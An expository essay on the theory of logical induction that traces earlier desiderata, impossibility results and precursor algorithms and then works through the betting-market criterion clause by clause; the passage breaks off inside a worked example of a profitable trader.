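# Logical Induction: Was Stating the Criterion the Main Achievement?

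## The problem of logical uncertainty and the claim about the criterion

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as an open conjecture or a claim about what a slow computer program will print. The theory comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They stated one condition on sequences of probability assignments, gave an algorithm that meets it, and proved that the condition implies many properties people had wanted from such a method.

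The theory deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Garrabrant and colleagues explain it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but still cannot predict the output. The input may have come from a coin toss that the observer did not see. That uncertainty is empirical, and someone has to look at the coin to remove it. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never calculated. That uncertainty is logical, because the observer needs no more facts about the outside world and could settle the question by thinking for longer.

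People often assign probabilities under this second kind of ignorance. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Yuan observes that most people who think about it would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed. Similarly, someone who hasn't yet tried any divisions could reasonably guess that a very large number N is prime with probability 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. Ordinary probability theory rules out these estimates, even though they seem sensible.

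Let φ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The argument takes two lines:

1. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ.
2. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so a reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2.

"Implies" here means that arithmetic proves the implication. Arithmetic does prove this one, since a long enough calculation proves any true statement about a particular digit of pi. The second line follows from the rules Yuan gives for a coherent probability assignment. A tautology gets probability 1. Equivalent statements get the same probability. For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the last two rules give P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and P(B) cannot be smaller than P(A).

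Under the same rules, every provable statement is equivalent to a tautology and so gets probability 1, and every refutable statement gets 0. A coherent reasoner must therefore give φ probability 1 or 0, depending on what the digit is, and can never give it 1/10. This is usually called logical omniscience, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines as the assumption that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

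Coherence allows some uncertainty about mathematics. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a probability distribution over the models of a theory, meaning the structures in which its axioms hold. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic can be unsure about a statement that those axioms neither prove nor refute, because it holds in some models and fails in others. But each digit of pi is the same in every model, so the reasoner must already be certain of it. Bayes' theorem gives the change in a probability when a reasoner learns something new. Because a provable statement already has probability 1, proving it changes nothing. Updating therefore cannot account for how a person's beliefs change when she calculates digits of pi.

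The argument depends on the coherence rules. In a 2016 review commissioned by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, an anonymous reviewer of an earlier MIRI paper noted that only coherent distributions force the values 0 and 1. Soares (2016) conceded this in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, but replied that if a distribution leaves variables named "φ" and "not φ" wholly uncorrelated, the names are only labels and the distribution does not help in reasoning about logic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the 2016 paper, says explicitly that reasoners cannot be uncertain about logical facts "so long as their beliefs respect basic logical constraints". The problem is then how far to loosen those constraints, and in what way.

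Some people doubt that there is a problem at all. The physicist Matt Leifer called logical omniscience a pseudo-problem in a comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recommended the paper (Aaronson 2016, *Stuff That's Happened*). Leifer criticised the Dutch book argument, the standard defence of the coherence rules. It holds that a rational person would never accept a Dutch book, a set of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss. Read literally, this is very demanding. A reasoner who sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 gives a sure profit to a bookie who has calculated that it is a 7. Leifer proposed that a rational agent need only refuse bets that the agent *believes* to be sure losses. Mathematicians could then bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational. He accepted the drawback that the probabilities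 of two exclusive statements need to add up only if the agent believes they are exclusive.

Benson-Tilsen replied in the same thread that the philosopher Ian Hacking had suggested something much like this in 1967, and that Ellery Eells had pointed out in 1990 that it is extremely weak, since it penalises a reasoner only for conflicting with facts the reasoner already knows. Benson-Tilsen also wrote that no program can compute the beliefs of anyone whose probabilities give the axioms of logic probability 1 and respect the connectives "and" and "or", so a faster computer would not solve the problem.

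Leifer's reading removes the contradiction. But it permits a probability of 9/10 that the digit is a 7 as readily as 1/10, as long as the reasoner hasn't yet calculated the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier proposals to suspend the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody proves that A implies B. Those proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be in the meantime. A theory that lets a reasoner be uncertain also has to specify which uncertain beliefs are good.

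### Desideratum, criterion, construction, derived property

Work on that question has produced several kinds of result, and readers can easily credit one kind with the merits of another. The example of sorting a list shows how they differ.

A *desideratum* is a single property that a good method should have. For a sorting program, two desiderata might be that the smallest item comes first and that no item goes missing. A program could satisfy both and still leave the rest of the list out of order.

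A *criterion* is a single formal condition that decides whether a candidate counts as a solution. For sorting, the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times, and no item may be larger than the one after it. Without the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A criterion can therefore be precise but wrong, and then even a flawless proof that a program meets it shows very little.

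A *construction* is an explicit algorithm together with a proof that it meets the criterion. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and combines them. Both meet the same criterion, which doesn't specify which algorithm to use, though merge sort is usually far quicker on long lists.

A *derived property* is a theorem about everything that meets the criterion. For example, in any sorted list, equal items are next to each other, and one can find an item by repeatedly halving the list. These properties follow from the list being sorted, so nobody has to prove them again for each new sorting program.

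One desideratum for reasoning under logical uncertainty is that a reasoner should give about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7, if there is no efficient way to guess the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967. The criterion in their 2016 paper, very roughly, treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. They also give an algorithm that sets such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use. They prove that any prices meeting the criterion end up at about 10% for those distant digits, so the older desideratum follows from the criterion.

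The comparison with sorting is imperfect because people could recognise a sorted list long before anybody formally defined one, while it was much less obvious what a correct answer would look like for logical uncertainty. Yuan asks separately which criteria a reasonable probability assignment should meet, and how hard it is to find an assignment that meets them. A theorem prover, human or machine, can start on the second question only after somebody has chosen the criteria.

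### The four premises

The main credit for logical induction could go to the algorithm, the proofs, or the criterion. Mathematicians sometimes report that the definitions were the hard part. David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew to be true, and straightforward to prove, from the moment he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that some theorem of the kind ought to exist and finding a framework in which he could state it simply. "Once I got the definitions right, the rest followed more or less organically", Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, though he adds that research is not always like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, took a similar view of the institute's work in an email that Soares reprinted. He thought the main benefit came from stating problems so clearly that others could see nobody had solved them, and the next from the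 simpler properties of whatever solution was found.

To hold that stating the criterion was the main achievement, one needs four premises:

1. Before 2016 the field had no agreed test of success.
2. Once Garrabrant had stated the criterion, an algorithm followed quickly.
3. The desired properties then followed from the criterion.
4. The criterion did not itself follow from the formal requirements already on the table.

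Each of these can fail while the other three stand.

The criterion filled a gap only if researchers had not already agreed on what a solution must do. The more direct evidence that they had not is in *Logical Induction*, where Garrabrant and colleagues name as a major obstacle that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and say that researchers therefore tended to draw up lists of desiderata instead. Garrabrant and colleagues had an interest in saying this, since they were presenting a new criterion. In January 2015 Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote, in an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists". This is weaker evidence, because researchers can lack a solution and still know exactly what would count as one, as number theorists do with Goldbach's conjecture.

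How quickly the algorithm was found matters because, if satisfying the criterion had taken years of hard mathematics, whoever did it would deserve much of the credit. Garrabrant dates the central idea and a first working algorithm to a single day in February 2016. Yet the paper that came out that September was about 130 pages long, and writing its proofs also took work.

Quick success could also mean that the criterion requires very little. A rule that a sorting program's output must be as long as its input is easy to satisfy, but almost nothing follows from it. Full coherence implies everything one could want from logic, but no program can achieve it. So the ease of the construction counts in the criterion's favour only if the desired properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desiderata and report that they designed their algorithm to meet just two, computability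 and resistance to efficient bookies, from which they derive ten more. They allow that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well it achieves some of them, since certain guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time. A sceptic could accept every proof and still say that the theorems are weaker than what people wanted.

The fourth premise is best read as a claim about whether the formal requirements of early 2016 were enough to lead a capable prover to the criterion, or to something equally good. Taken literally, it is true of every definition, since nobody deduces a definition from anything, and so it proves nothing about this one. There were two requirements, one concerning logical relations between statements, such as the fact that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and the other concerning statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. Before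 the criterion appeared, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that after a year's work the researchers could achieve either property but found it difficult to get both at once. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares wrote that the simple algorithms for the two had seemed "quite incompatible".

That conflict was between algorithms, and it left open whether some other algorithm could satisfy both requirements. Finding one was already a well-posed mathematical problem, and someone might have solved it without thinking of a market. Such an algorithm might also have had the other properties, or it might have met only the two requirements.

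## What was asked for before the criterion, and why it did not settle the problem

Researchers have written down what they want from a theory of logical uncertainty since at least 1950. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these desiderata and traced most of them to earlier authors. They offered the list in place of a definition of success, which they thought nobody had. That view would be wrong if the items, or exact versions of them, already determined what a solution had to be. The field would then have had a standard before 2016, and the new criterion would have added less than it seems to.

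### The seventeen desiderata

The first three items on the list concern logic and computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace two of them to I. J. Good in 1950. One is computability, which requires that some program be able to calculate the probabilities. The other is approximate coherence. For example, if a reasoner knows that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 when its input is 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1, even if running the program would take centuries. The remaining item, limit coherence, goes back to Haim Gaifman, who made the notion of coherence exact in 1964. It requires that the probabilities settle down, as thinking time grows without bound, to values that obey all the rules of logic and probability. It does not restrict the probabilities on any particular day, so a limit-coherent reasoner could give 100% to both outputs until the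 day the program stops.

Other items concern learning from examples. They include Leonard Savage's 10% for a distant digit of pi and calibration, an idea as old as Pascal, which requires that about 30% of the statements to which a reasoner gives 30% be true. Gaifman also wanted a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true generalisation to approach certainty about it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff set a standard for predicting sequences of data with a weighted mixture of predictors that does nearly as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. No program can calculate that mixture, but a good reasoner with enough time should match it. Reasoners should also have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem. And they should let a new theory gain credit from facts they already knew, as physicists did when general relativity explained an old anomaly in the orbit of Mercury.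 Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a perfect Bayesian cannot do this, because such a reasoner has been updating the probability of every hypothesis from the start.

Two items rule out overconfidence. Non-dogmatism, which goes back to Rudolf Carnap, forbids probabilities of 0 or 1 for sentences that nobody has refuted or proved. A stronger version covers infinite sets of axioms. For example, it requires a positive probability that the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, are all true. The earliest formal statement of the stronger version that Garrabrant and colleagues know of is in Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012).

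Two more requirements concern a reasoner's beliefs about her own mind. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should know that she knows it. She should also trust herself, which means expecting her future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this second requirement to David Hilbert.

The remaining four requirements concern the use of the probabilities. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 wanted a weakened Dutch book condition that a limited reasoner could meet. The method should run fast enough to be practical. It should focus on the questions that matter for a decision, as Savage suggested when he asked for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. And it should give sensible answers to questions with impossible premises, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were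 false.

Most people would accept most of these requirements, but they are hard to use as a test because they are worded informally, and making the wording exact can be most of the work. Garrabrant and colleagues call Savage's requirement "difficult to state formally". They are also unsure whether Hintikka's is desirable, since it is unclear how many times over a person should know that she knows something.

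A candidate can also satisfy individual items trivially. Consider a reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until he finds a proof of it, and 1 from then on. A program could do this without estimating anything. Every theorem ends up at 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible outputs never add up to more than 1. Limit coherence excludes him, because if the axioms leave a sentence undecided, it and its negation both stay at 0 forever, when their probabilities should add up to 1. A reasoner who gives every sentence probability 1/2 avoids that fault and is never dogmatic. He is also perfectly calibrated on any collection of settled sentences that includes the negation of each, since exactly half of them are true. He fails because he never comes to believe a theorem.

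The full list of requirements excludes every useless candidate, but it also excludes all the others.

### Requirements that cannot hold together

The trouble comes from Gaifman's requirement about generalisations, called Gaifman inductivity. It applies to statements of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". Logicians call such a statement Π1 when a finite calculation can check each case. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1 because a computer can check any particular even number by searching for the two primes. If a Π1 statement is true, a reasoner with unlimited time will eventually confirm each of its cases. Gaifman inductivity therefore requires the statement's probability to approach 1, whether or not a proof exists.

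No method can combine this with computability and limit coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues state the fact without a proof, but a short argument is available. Write P_n(φ) for the probability that the reasoner gives to φ on day n, and P(φ) for the limit of these values. Gödel showed how to construct sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. Since a program calculates P_n, a sentence can also refer to its own probability. Let D be the following claim:

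> The probability of D is below 1/2 on the first day N after which it always stays within 1/8 of its value on day N.

Such a day exists because the probabilities converge. The statement that they stay within 1/8 of P_N(D) from then on is true, and it is Π1 because any one later day can be checked by calculation. So its probability approaches 1. Further calculations show that no earlier day qualifies and give the exact value of P_N(D). These facts prove D if P_N(D) is below 1/2 and refute it otherwise.

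If they prove D, limit coherence requires P(D) = 1, but P(D) is at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. If they refute D, limit coherence requires P(D) = 0, but P(D) is at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. Neither case is possible, so no method has all three properties.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a conflict that requires much less coherence. Their result dates from a July 2013 workshop, and MIRI released the report in December 2014. According to their abstract, if a reasoner converges to certainty about true Π1 statements and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where we can again check the rest by calculation. One example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

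The idea here also uses self-reference. Let G be the claim that, for every positive threshold, the probability of G is below that threshold on infinitely many days. Suppose G is false. Then from some day on, its probability stays at or above some fixed positive level, say 1/100. The statement that it stays there from that day on is Π1 and true, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. But this statement is incompatible with G, and the probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot sum to more than 1, so the probability of G must approach 0. This contradicts its staying at or above 1/100. So G is true, and its probability therefore approaches 0.

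The reasoner has become certain that a true statement is false, although no sound set of axioms could refute that statement. This is dogmatism, so Garrabrant and colleagues report the result as a conflict among computability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and "a very weak form" of limit coherence.

The post *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves that another clash arises for beliefs conditional on a theory. Under the definition of coherence it uses, a reasoner must sometimes give conditional probability 1 to a statement that the theory does not prove.

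Researchers had to drop something from the list, and in practice they dropped different things. Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilities on sentences in an expressive logic*, included the confirmation of universal generalisations in their wish-list, which they turned into technical requirements. Sawin and Demski proved that the resulting distribution has no computable approximation. Demski's 2012 proposal has a computable approximation and a coherent limit, so by the argument about D it cannot be Gaifman inductive. Each proposal met its own standard but not the other's. This disagreement supports the premise that the field had no agreed test of success, and it is more independent evidence than the remark in *Logical Induction*.

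### The Demski prior

A few researchers, most of them connected with MIRI, then turned individual items into exact mathematical targets. Demski's prior, which builds a theory at random, already solved the problem of limit coherence. The process starts with no sentences. It draws one at random from a simple grammar, keeps it only if it is consistent with those already kept, and repeats this forever. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory.

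These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so a draw adds it sooner or later, and its probability is 1. A draw never adds a contradiction, so a contradiction has probability 0. For any sentence A, a draw eventually adds either A or its negation, but never both, so their probabilities sum to 1.

The process is not computable, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time, backtracks if it finds one, and raises the time limit after each sampled theory. Every inconsistency can be found in finite time, so undetected ones become rare as the limit rises, and the proportion of sampled theories that contain φ approaches the right value.

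But the approximation guarantees nothing about the probabilities along the way. Jeremy Hahn wrote up a MIRI workshop on what a prior over logical sentences should look like. One condition he listed is that a reasoner who learns that 90% of a sequence of statements are true should give any particular one a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires a different value. He called this "both subtle and difficult to formalize", and most of the discussion was about it.

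*Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives an example in which the Demski prior fails the condition. Suppose there is evidence that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. Some of these numbers are hard to calculate, such as the whole-number part of pi times 7^(7^(7^7)), reduced modulo 10^100. The probability that Q holds for such a number should be 0.9, but the prior gives about 0.5. This is probably because the number has a short description, so a random draw can settle the question directly, in either direction about equally often, regardless of the 90%.

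A separate complaint about such priors, explained in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, was that incorporating a newly observed proof did not look like a Bayesian update under any of the options considered.

Scott Garrabrant came to the subject from outside MIRI. In his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he recalls working in 2013 on his own distribution over complete theories. That December he described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from a local meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own proposal, and Garrabrant later agreed that Demski's was better. He also learned that Demski was "almost the only person" besides himself attempting this, so any consensus on what counted as success would have involved very few people.

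### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a sufficiently distant digit is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a target unrelated to coherence. He called it the Benford test, after Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring collections of numbers. Under the law, 1 comes first with frequency log10(2), or about 30.1%. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow the law.

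Garrabrant's history describes the Benford test using the Ackermann function, a standard example of extremely fast growth. The version he published with colleagues uses a similar sequence, 3↑ⁿ3. Its first member is 3³ = 27, and its second is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. Garrabrant and his colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit. All of these numbers are powers of 3. If someone must quickly estimate the probability that a late one begins with a 1, the only reasonable answer seems to be log10(2), about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for these claims converge to that value while its running time stays within a set bound. The bound may be enormous, but the sequence eventually outgrows it.

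A program can pass by simply printing log10(2) whenever it meets a sentence of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues admit this, and they put the real difficulty into a generalised test. It relies on what they call an irreducible pattern with probability p. This is a sequence of sentences, each provable or refutable, whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from flips of a coin that lands "true" with probability p. More exactly, let a program W that is k bits long select some of the sentences within the time limit, and look at the first m it selects. For every W and every m of at least 3, the fraction of true sentences among them must differ from p by less than

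c · k · √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. They took the formula from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the results of real coin flips stray from their average. To pass the generalised test, an algorithm must converge to p on every irreducible pattern. That the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern is itself a conjecture. If it holds, every algorithm that passes the generalised test also passes the original one.

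The group found nothing that worked for about six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly". To estimate the probability that a sentence is true, it goes through short programs X that pick out classes containing that sentence, such as claims about the first digits of huge powers of 3. It compares each candidate probability with the fraction of truths among the members of the class it has time to settle. Other short programs Y restrict the comparison to subclasses, to expose patterns that a single overall frequency would hide. The algorithm scores each candidate against each Y, using the X that best combines a short program with a close match, and outputs the candidate whose worst score is best.

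The algorithm's weakness is almost the reverse of the Demski prior's. It converges to 1 on provable sentences and to 0 on refutable ones, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether it converges at all on sentences that the axioms leave undecided, let alone whether the limits are coherent. When Garrabrant noticed this, around May 2015, he set out to get both properties from one algorithm, partly because he hoped that combining them would force him to find something less hacky.

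### Inductive coherence

That July he took what he calls "the first noticeable step" towards the combination, by strengthening limit coherence so that it restricts beliefs before the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, gave the formal version. They consider sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... that a program can write out quickly, reaching the nth within a time polynomial in n. The proofs of these sentences may be far longer than that. A method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

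1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. The probability of φₙ on day n converges whenever each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next.
3. Given three quick sequences, of whose nth members exactly one is provably true for each n, the probabilities of those nth members on day n add up to a total that approaches 1.

Most of the content is in the last condition. If φₙ is a theorem for every n and the other two sentences are always contradictions, then exactly one of the three is true. The probabilities of the contradictions approach 0, so the probability of φₙ on day n must approach 1. So if a fast program can list theorems, the reasoner has to start believing them about as quickly as the program lists them, even when the shortest proofs are much too long to find. This rules out a reasoner who keeps each sentence at probability 0 until it finds a proof. By similar steps,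 provably equivalent sentences must get nearly equal probabilities. Inductive coherence also implies limit coherence, because a program can quickly write out a sequence that repeats one sentence forever.

Garrabrant had a definition but no algorithm that satisfied it. A couple of months later, Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified Demski prior did. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant's series of posts, credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. The modified prior, which Garrabrant and Fallenstein had developed with Demski, draws random programs instead of random sentences and adds everything a program prints, so long as the result is consistent. This helps because a single short program can print a long list of sentences that the original prior would have to draw separately. The chance that some draw picks this program approaches 1 as the number of draws grows.

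The result still did not cover the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to assign a 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. They write that it is "not yet clear how to reconcile" their framework with the work on the Benford test, and that a definition of reasonable uncertainty about computations would probably need further constraints.

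### The stronger test, and the question still open

In Berkeley in November 2015, Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the Benford test than the earlier one. It was based on sleeping experts, a machine learning technique that combines the forecasts of many hypotheses and lets each of them abstain. A hypothesis about the first digits of huge numbers could give probabilities on days when such a claim comes up and abstain on all other days. The algorithm passed the Benford test but did not achieve limit coherence.

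The following month Garrabrant devised a harder version of the test, which this algorithm failed. He thought the new version was closer to limit coherence, and he solved it in January 2016 using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose. He does not define the harder test in his history, but the solution is probably the one in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), since he and Taylor began writing a paper on it straight away.

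Their paper treats the prediction of long computations as a problem of learning from feedback that arrives later and later. A learner has a pool of forecasters and must work out which to follow. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the obvious method, adding up each forecaster's errors, fails. The forecasters predict the result of a fair coin flip once. They then make ten predictions about the next flip before seeing its result, a hundred about the one after that, and so on.

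The best forecast for each coin is always 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has an error of either 0 or 1. Predictions about each new coin make up about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so whenever a coin lands heads, the gambler's average error falls to at most 1/10, below the 1/4 from always forecasting 1/2. Whenever a coin lands tails, the gambler's average error rises above 1/4 again, and these reversals continue forever. If the pool contains both this gambler and one who always forecasts tails, no learner can keep its average error close to that of the best forecaster in the pool.

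Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a thinned-out series of predictions, each made after the forecasters have learned the result of the previous one. The gambler then gets one bet per coin and loses in the long run. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp converges to those predictions there. The guarantee does not cover forecasters whose predictions are good but not the best possible. It also applies to random outcomes, whereas the results of computations are fixed. Extending it to computations would require a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to fast programs, and they knew of no satisfactory one. On speed, they write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". They also had no reason to expect EvOp to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to roughly 1, so coherence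 was still missing.

Garrabrant and colleagues had already stated the combined goal exactly in October 2015. The last question in their paper on the Benford test is whether some algorithm passes the generalised test and also converges on every sentence to the values of one coherent distribution. The algorithms in that paper assign each sentence a probability only once, so they had to explain what it means to converge on a sentence ψ. They used the sequence ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on, whose members all have the same meaning and come up later and later.

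This definition also rules out the simple fix of sending sentences with long strings of negations to the Demski prior, so that they converge, and all others to the Benford algorithm. An irreducible pattern can consist entirely of sentences with long strings of negations, for instance if such a string is put in front of every claim about 3↑ⁿ3. The Demski prior has no particular tendency to match how often these sentences are true.

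The premise that the field had no agreed test of success therefore needs qualifying. From late 2015 a handful of people had a precise problem, and anyone could have checked a proposed solution to it. But they did not present the problem as a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty. It left out most of the seventeen desiderata, and Garrabrant treated it partly as a way to find a better idea. In January 2016 he had one algorithm that passed the Benford test and another with a coherent limit, but none that did both.

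## The logical induction criterion, clause by clause

The criterion that Garrabrant and his colleagues published in September 2016 concerns betting, and mentions neither the digits of pi nor coherent limits. A market meets the criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits that market. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still introduces the criterion to other mathematicians with the looser slogan about unlimited profit at limited risk. Both versions are short because their terms have long definitions, some of which contain conditions that readers would not guess from the slogan.

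### The definitions in order

Fix a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic. A *pricing* is a computable function P that gives every sentence of the language a fraction between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day:

P_1, P_2, P_3, ...

If P_n(φ) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may buy or sell shares of φ at 75 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner who will either buy or sell at 75 cents is treating φ as 75% likely, so the price also serves as a probability. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a sentence and its negation may cost 90 cents each.

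Garrabrant and colleagues explain the daily lists with a sentence stating that a long row of ones adds up to an even number, which most people have to count to check. To separate what a reasoner already believes from what she could still work out, they have her write down her beliefs by filling in one column of a large spreadsheet every day. A single fixed list would not work if it also had to be coherent. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that when a well-known framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no program can compute them. The most natural weaker framework, based on provability instead of truth, allows probabilities that arithmetic can define but no program can compute. A market avoids this problem because each day's list only has to be computable, and it may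 contain mistakes that later lists correct.

A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before:

D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ ...

D_n is everything proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. It could also be an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is a "rather barren notion" of deduction, since the definition alone doesn't require the sentences to follow from anything. For most of their theorems, they also assume that the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict a chosen consistent theory.

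A *world* W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it obeys Boolean logic and makes every sentence in D_n true. Obeying Boolean logic means, for example, that W(not φ) = 1 − W(φ), and that W(φ and ψ) = 1 exactly when W(φ) = W(ψ) = 1. PC(D_n) is the set of worlds plausible on day n.

This is a weak notion of consistency, because Boolean logic concerns only words such as "not", "and" and "or", and treats "1+1=2" as a single unit. On the first day, some plausible worlds therefore make 1+1=2 false, and others make Goldbach's conjecture true in general but false for the number 100. Each new proof eliminates some of these worlds. The criterion uses this weak notion because a reasoner can check by calculation whether a finite part of a world fits Boolean logic and the sentences proved so far, but cannot in general tell whether a world is consistent with arithmetic.

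A *trading strategy* for day n is an expression of the form

T_n = ξ_1 · (φ_1 − P_n(φ_1)) + ... + ξ_k · (φ_k − P_n(φ_k)).

Each bracket means "buy one share of this sentence at today's price", and each ξ is the number of shares, with a negative number for a sale. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example of one day's trading, the trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents each, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47.

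The value of those holdings depends on the world. If 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader has $4 in shares and owes $1 on the share of Goldbach, which leaves it 53 cents ahead. If the conjecture is false, the trader is $1.53 ahead. Until somebody proves that 1+1=2, it is false in some plausible worlds, and in the worst of them the trader is $6.47 behind.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells may depend on prices. Each ξ is a formula that can contain the price of any sentence on any day through day n. It can also use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the operation 1/max(1, x), which allows division without the risk of dividing by zero. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents. One strategy in *Logical Induction* takes the price difference in dollars, 0.2, then buys that many shares of the cheaper sentence and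 sells the same number of the more expensive one. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so their payoffs cancel out and the trader keeps 4 cents.

All formulas built this way are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the number of shares only slightly. A strategy therefore cannot buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, because the order would jump from +1 to −1 at 50 cents.

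A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, T_1, T_2, T_3, and so on. It is *efficiently computable* if some program, given n, writes out T_n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n³ + 5. T_n is a formula with blanks for the market's prices, so the program can write it without computing them.

After n days, W(T_1 + ... + T_n) is the trader's net worth as judged by the world W. It consists of the trader's cash, plus a dollar for each share it holds in a sentence that W makes true, minus a dollar for each such share it has sold. The definition of exploitation collects all the plausible judgements from all days into one set:

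{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W ∈ PC(D_n) }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. The lower bound can be any finite amount and can differ from trader to trader, but losses must stay within it in every plausible world on every day. Gains must eventually exceed any given amount in at least one plausible world, even if they are smaller in others.

A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits is a *logical inductor*.

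### Two profitable traders

Suppose the sentence "1+1=2", which we call φ, costs 50 cents every day, and the deductive process releases a proof of it on day 10. A trader buys one share of φ a day. Its strategy on day n is φ − P_n(φ), which a program can write almost instantly. After n days it has spent n/2 dollars and holds n shares, so its net worth in a world W is n · (W(φ) − 1/2) dollars.

| Day | Spent so far | Worth if 1+1=2 is false | Worth if 1+1=2 is true |
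|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
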